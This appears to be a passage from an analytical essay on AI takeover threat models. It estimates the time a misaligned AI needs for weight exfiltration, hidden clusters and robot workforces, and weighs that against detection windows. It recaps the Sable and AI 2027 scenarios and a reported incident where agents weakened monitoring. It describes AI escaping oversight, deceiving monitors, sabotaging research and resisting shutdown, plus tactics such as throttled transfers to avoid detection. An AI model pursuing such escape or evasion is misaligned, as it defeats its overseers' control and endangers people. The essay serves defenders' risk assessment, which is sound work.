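| Reaching the weights | Minutes | 15 hours | 43 hours | Copying itself elsewhere (low); How long a cyber disruption lasts (test break-ins) |
| Sending one terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 20 days | Copying itself elsewhere |
| Starting a copy | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours | Copying itself elsewhere |
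| Getting chips for a cluster | Hours | 3 weeks | 2 months | Computing power and money |
| Building a robot workforce | 4 years | 12 years | 50 years | Robots and industry |
| Detection | 1 hour | 14 days | 68 days | How long defenders take to notice |
| Decision and containment | 30 minutes | 1 day | 10 days | Whether known copies can be shut down |

The last two rows add up to windows of about 1.5 hours, 15 days and 78 days. The high detection figure already includes the 22 days after OpenAI's responders traced the messages and let the test run.

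### One copy reaching an outside machine

An AI needs about an hour to escape if it has a fast connection and already has permission to read the weights. With the middle values, it needs about 20 hours. If it has to hide the transfer by using only 5 percent of a capped connection, it needs about 22 days.

| Time needed | Window of 1.5 hours | Window of 15 days | Window of 78 days |
|---|---|---|---|
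| 1 hour | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 20 hours | Stopped | Escapes | Escapes |
| 22 days | Stopped | Stopped | Escapes |

The AI escapes in six of the nine combinations without disrupting anything. In the other three it would have to delay the responders by about 18 hours, a week or three weeks, while its own transfer kept running.

The outcome of this scenario depends on the cap on outgoing data and the speed of detection. The developer needs both protections, because without a cap the weights can be stolen in an hour despite a fast monitor, and with a cap they can still be stolen slowly if nobody looks. The time the AI needs to reach the weights is the least certain input, since the break-in figures come from a test network with no staff watching. If a rule requiring two people's approval delayed the AI by more than two weeks, the AI would fail in the middle case too.

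Comparing single figures also leaves out the chance that the AI finishes unnoticed. At the median intruder's 4.8 percent daily chance of discovery, an AI that needs 20 hours has a 96 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. One that needs 22 days still has a 34 percent chance, although the table lists it as stopped when the window is 15 days.

### A paid-for cluster surviving three months

Most of the time needed for this goal is fixed, since the AI has to keep its rented or purchased chips running for 90 days. Setting up the cluster brings the total to between 90 and 150 days. The 1.5-hour window does not apply, because a developer does not monitor the reasoning of copies running on somebody else's machines.

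Windows of 15 and 78 days are too short. A window of 17 months, the time Stuxnet went unnoticed, is long enough even for the slowest setup. Whether the AI has enough time therefore depends on how well it hides. At the median intruder's rate of discovery, a cluster has about a 1 percent chance of lasting 90 days. At a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, the rate used to illustrate a hidden copy under "Deciding what the window is for", the chance is 86 percent. To have an even chance of lasting 90 days, the AI must keep the daily risk of discovery below 0.8 percent, about a sixth of the median intruder's.

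Money is less of a constraint over three months than over several years. Renting chips for one copy costs about $77,000 for the three months, so a single theft or gift could pay for it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes a language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, that posted requests for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its audience. The account attracted that money by being famous, which an AI could not do while staying hidden.

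A blackout would not help here, because it would end long before the 90 days were over.

### A robot workforce large enough to do without people

Even the shortest estimate, four years, is nearly three times as long as Stuxnet's 17 months. An AI could not build such a workforce secretly under any combination of the inputs, and even in the closest case a disruption would have to add about two and a half years to the time available.

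The outcome depends mainly on how much of the robot workforce people build willingly. If they build all of it, the window opens only when the AI seizes the robots. A short disruption could help the AI at that point, since it would no longer need people to keep its power on. But assessing this scenario requires evidence about factories and consent much more than about hacking.

### When each gain lengthens the next window

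The scenarios so far treat the window as fixed, but an AI may be able to use one window to lengthen the next. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes hidden agents that weaken a company's monitoring and then recruit the company's next model, which is better at weakening the monitoring.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine agents that start with a median detection time of 14 days and halve their daily risk of discovery every fortnight. They have a 50 percent chance of surviving the first fortnight, 71 percent for the next and 84 percent for the one after. The chance of surviving every fortnight, however many there are, is

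0.5^(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.5² = 25 percent

Without the improvement, the agents' chance of lasting 14 weeks would be less than 1 percent. If each halving took four weeks instead of two, their long-run chance would be 6 percent. With two-week halving, the first two weeks are as dangerous to the agents as all the later weeks combined, so defenders gain most by looking early.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that gains build on each other. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A gain can also outlast the agents that made it. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different model from those that had left the stolen key behind.

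But defenders can also improve between windows, and nobody has observed agents halving their risk repeatedly. Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first link, a lasting hidden deployment. She also wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This figure is her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved since the milder cheating of six months earlier, not a probability.

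### Multiplying the chances

The chance that a plan with several stages succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the AI completed the earlier ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 AIs attempt the same plan. If 600 escape, half of those keep a cluster for three months, and a tenth of those 300 obtain a robot workforce, then 30 complete the plan (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3 percent).

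People often estimate each stage separately instead, which works only if the stages are independent. Suppose an AI seems to have a 50 percent chance at each of three stages. Multiplying gives 12.5 percent. But perhaps the figure is 50 percent only because nobody knows whether the AI is strong, with a 90 percent chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. If the two are equally likely, the chance of completing all three is

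½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5 percent

This is almost three times as high, because an AI that succeeds at the first stage is probably a strong one.

Dependence between the stages can also lower the overall probability. If half of escape attempts succeed and half of the escaped AIs survive three months, the chance of both is 25 percent. If the AI escapes by causing a blackout that sets off a worldwide search, perhaps only a tenth of escaped AIs survive, and the chance of both is 5 percent. An estimate will overstate the danger if it combines the escape rate for a plan that sets off a search with the survival rate for one that doesn't.

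The product also covers only one attempt. If an AI makes ten independent attempts, each with a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26 percent. But the attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since developers can learn from any failure they notice.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, develops a misaligned AI researcher called Agent-4. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor. In September 2027, staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could expose it. In October, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

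| Date | What the AI gains | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Permission to continue | The committee's vote |
| November and December 2027 | A successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims | The company deploys it, and officials consult it for hours a day |
| 2028 | Factories that make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Governments waive regulations, investors pay, and workers follow its instructions |
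| 2029 | A merger with the Chinese AI, presented as a peace deal | Both governments install the joint successor |
| Mid-2030 | Permission to expand into areas where people live, after which it kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Captured governments and media raise little resistance |

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, how long people take to decide determines the outcome. People detect the problem within weeks but never order a lasting stop. Kokotajlo and colleagues think December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control, so the AI needs about two months of indecision to secure its position. It then needs another two and a half years before it can do without people. In their alternative ending, which starts from the same committee decision, people remain in control.

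The AI gains this time through ordinary lobbying, useful advice and fear of China, without using a blackout. By December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but it judges this too risky while people might still shut it down. According to a shorter summary of *AI 2027*, the AI can easily arrange a smooth rollout because people wanted one anyway.

Robot production is the least plausible part of the schedule. Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 humanoids for 2026 is about 4,200 a month. Reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 would take about eight doublings in two years, or one every three months. The scenario reaches that rate by converting existing factories and counting many kinds of robot. Both make the figure more plausible, but the conversions mean that the AI cannot keep to the schedule unless factory owners and governments consent.

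Kokotajlo and colleagues say that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. By September 2025, when Rodriguez interviewed him, Kokotajlo's median forecast for such AI had moved to 2029. Slower progress would give the committee more chances to change its mind, which matters a great deal because the story's outcome depends on one vote.

The scenario also includes a theft about as fast as the low estimate for an escape. Chinese spies take a three-terabyte model from OpenBrain in under two hours. An AI monitor notices the unusual transfer, but the weights still get out. The spies' speed depends on years of infiltration and an insider's access, and an AI would need equivalent access to count on escaping that quickly.

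In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the race ending, arguing that extinction by biological weapons would be far from certain if both sides had the powers of advanced AI. The objection is strong if people still have capable AI that works for them, but in the race ending they have lost it by 2029, when the only rival AI makes a deal with the misaligned one. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether every leading AI would be misaligned and willing to make such a deal.

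### Sable, the AI that escapes

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a story in which an AI escapes. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. Within an hour, Sable's reasoning changes into a form that the safety monitors no longer recognise. Sable shapes its thoughts so that the next round of training will build its plan into later copies. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies on their networks begin to coordinate, steal the eight-terabyte weights file and obtain 2,000 chips to run a copy that nobody monitors.

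The escape fits the estimates for a poorly guarded developer. Sending the eight terabytes of weights would take about 18 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but 74 days at 10 megabits per second. Holding the weights in memory would take at least 100 H100 chips, so 2,000 chips could run up to 20 copies. Renting all 2,000 would cost about $3.2 million a month at the lowest price, and a sum like Truth_Terminal's $50 million would last about 15 months.

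Sable's survival is harder to explain. It spends two months gathering money and helpers. After another three months, its main concern is rival AI projects, which it sabotages. It becomes superintelligent three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory. Sable would need a daily risk of discovery about 75 times lower than the median human intruder's to have an even chance of staying hidden that long. The unreadable reasoning explains part of that advantage, but Sable also has to avoid mistakes in thefts, frauds and dealings with many people.

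Sable later gains time by releasing a virus that causes cancer. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and survivors depend on a smaller version of Sable to design their treatments. Every AI chip in the world runs this smaller version, and people stop resisting robots because workers are scarce. Unlike a blackout, this disruption can last for years without shutting Sable down, because the power stays on and people have a reason to keep the AI running.

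Sable needs people until it becomes superintelligent and, in about a week, invents molecular factories. Before then, engineers train its plan into its successors, customers run its copies, and a human intermediary keeps robots for it in a barn. Sable chooses a disease that lets it decide whom to save because it still needs people to maintain its infrastructure. There is less evidence for the one-week invention than for any other timing in the story. If the invention took ten years, Sable would have to manage a sick and suspicious population for ten years longer.

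AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Sable in its video retelling reasons in tokens and runs as many separate copies, as current models do. The producers wanted to show that a dangerous scenario may not need a major breakthrough. Their change makes Sable's abilities easier to believe but its secrecy harder to maintain, because monitors can read reasoning that an AI writes in words.

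Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of their scenario as illustration and only the ending as a prediction. They compare it to a game against the chess engine Stockfish, whose moves nobody can foresee but whose victory is easy to predict. The comparison is fair for an AI that already has resources comparable to its opponents'. It is less helpful for judging whether a window is long enough, because Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while an escaping AI has to acquire resources before people stop it.

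### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting the whole outage as time gained | The writer gives the length of the blackout but names nobody who lost the ability to stop the AI |
| Ignoring what the disruption costs the AI | Its servers, bank accounts and helpers carry on as normal during the blackout |
| Comparing the AI at its fastest with defenders at their slowest | The AI's speeds come from tests without defenders, and no defender uses a data cap or a telephone |
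| Assuming that every defence works | Somebody answers every alert and has the authority to act |
| Stopping the clock at detection | An employee notices the AI, and the story treats the danger as over |
| Starting the clock at the last move | The takeover lasts hours, but the robots and permissions it needs are already in place |
| Multiplying separate guesses | A tiny total comes from chances that take no account of success at earlier stages |
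| Leaving out the chance of failure | Many events have to go right in a row, and all of them do |
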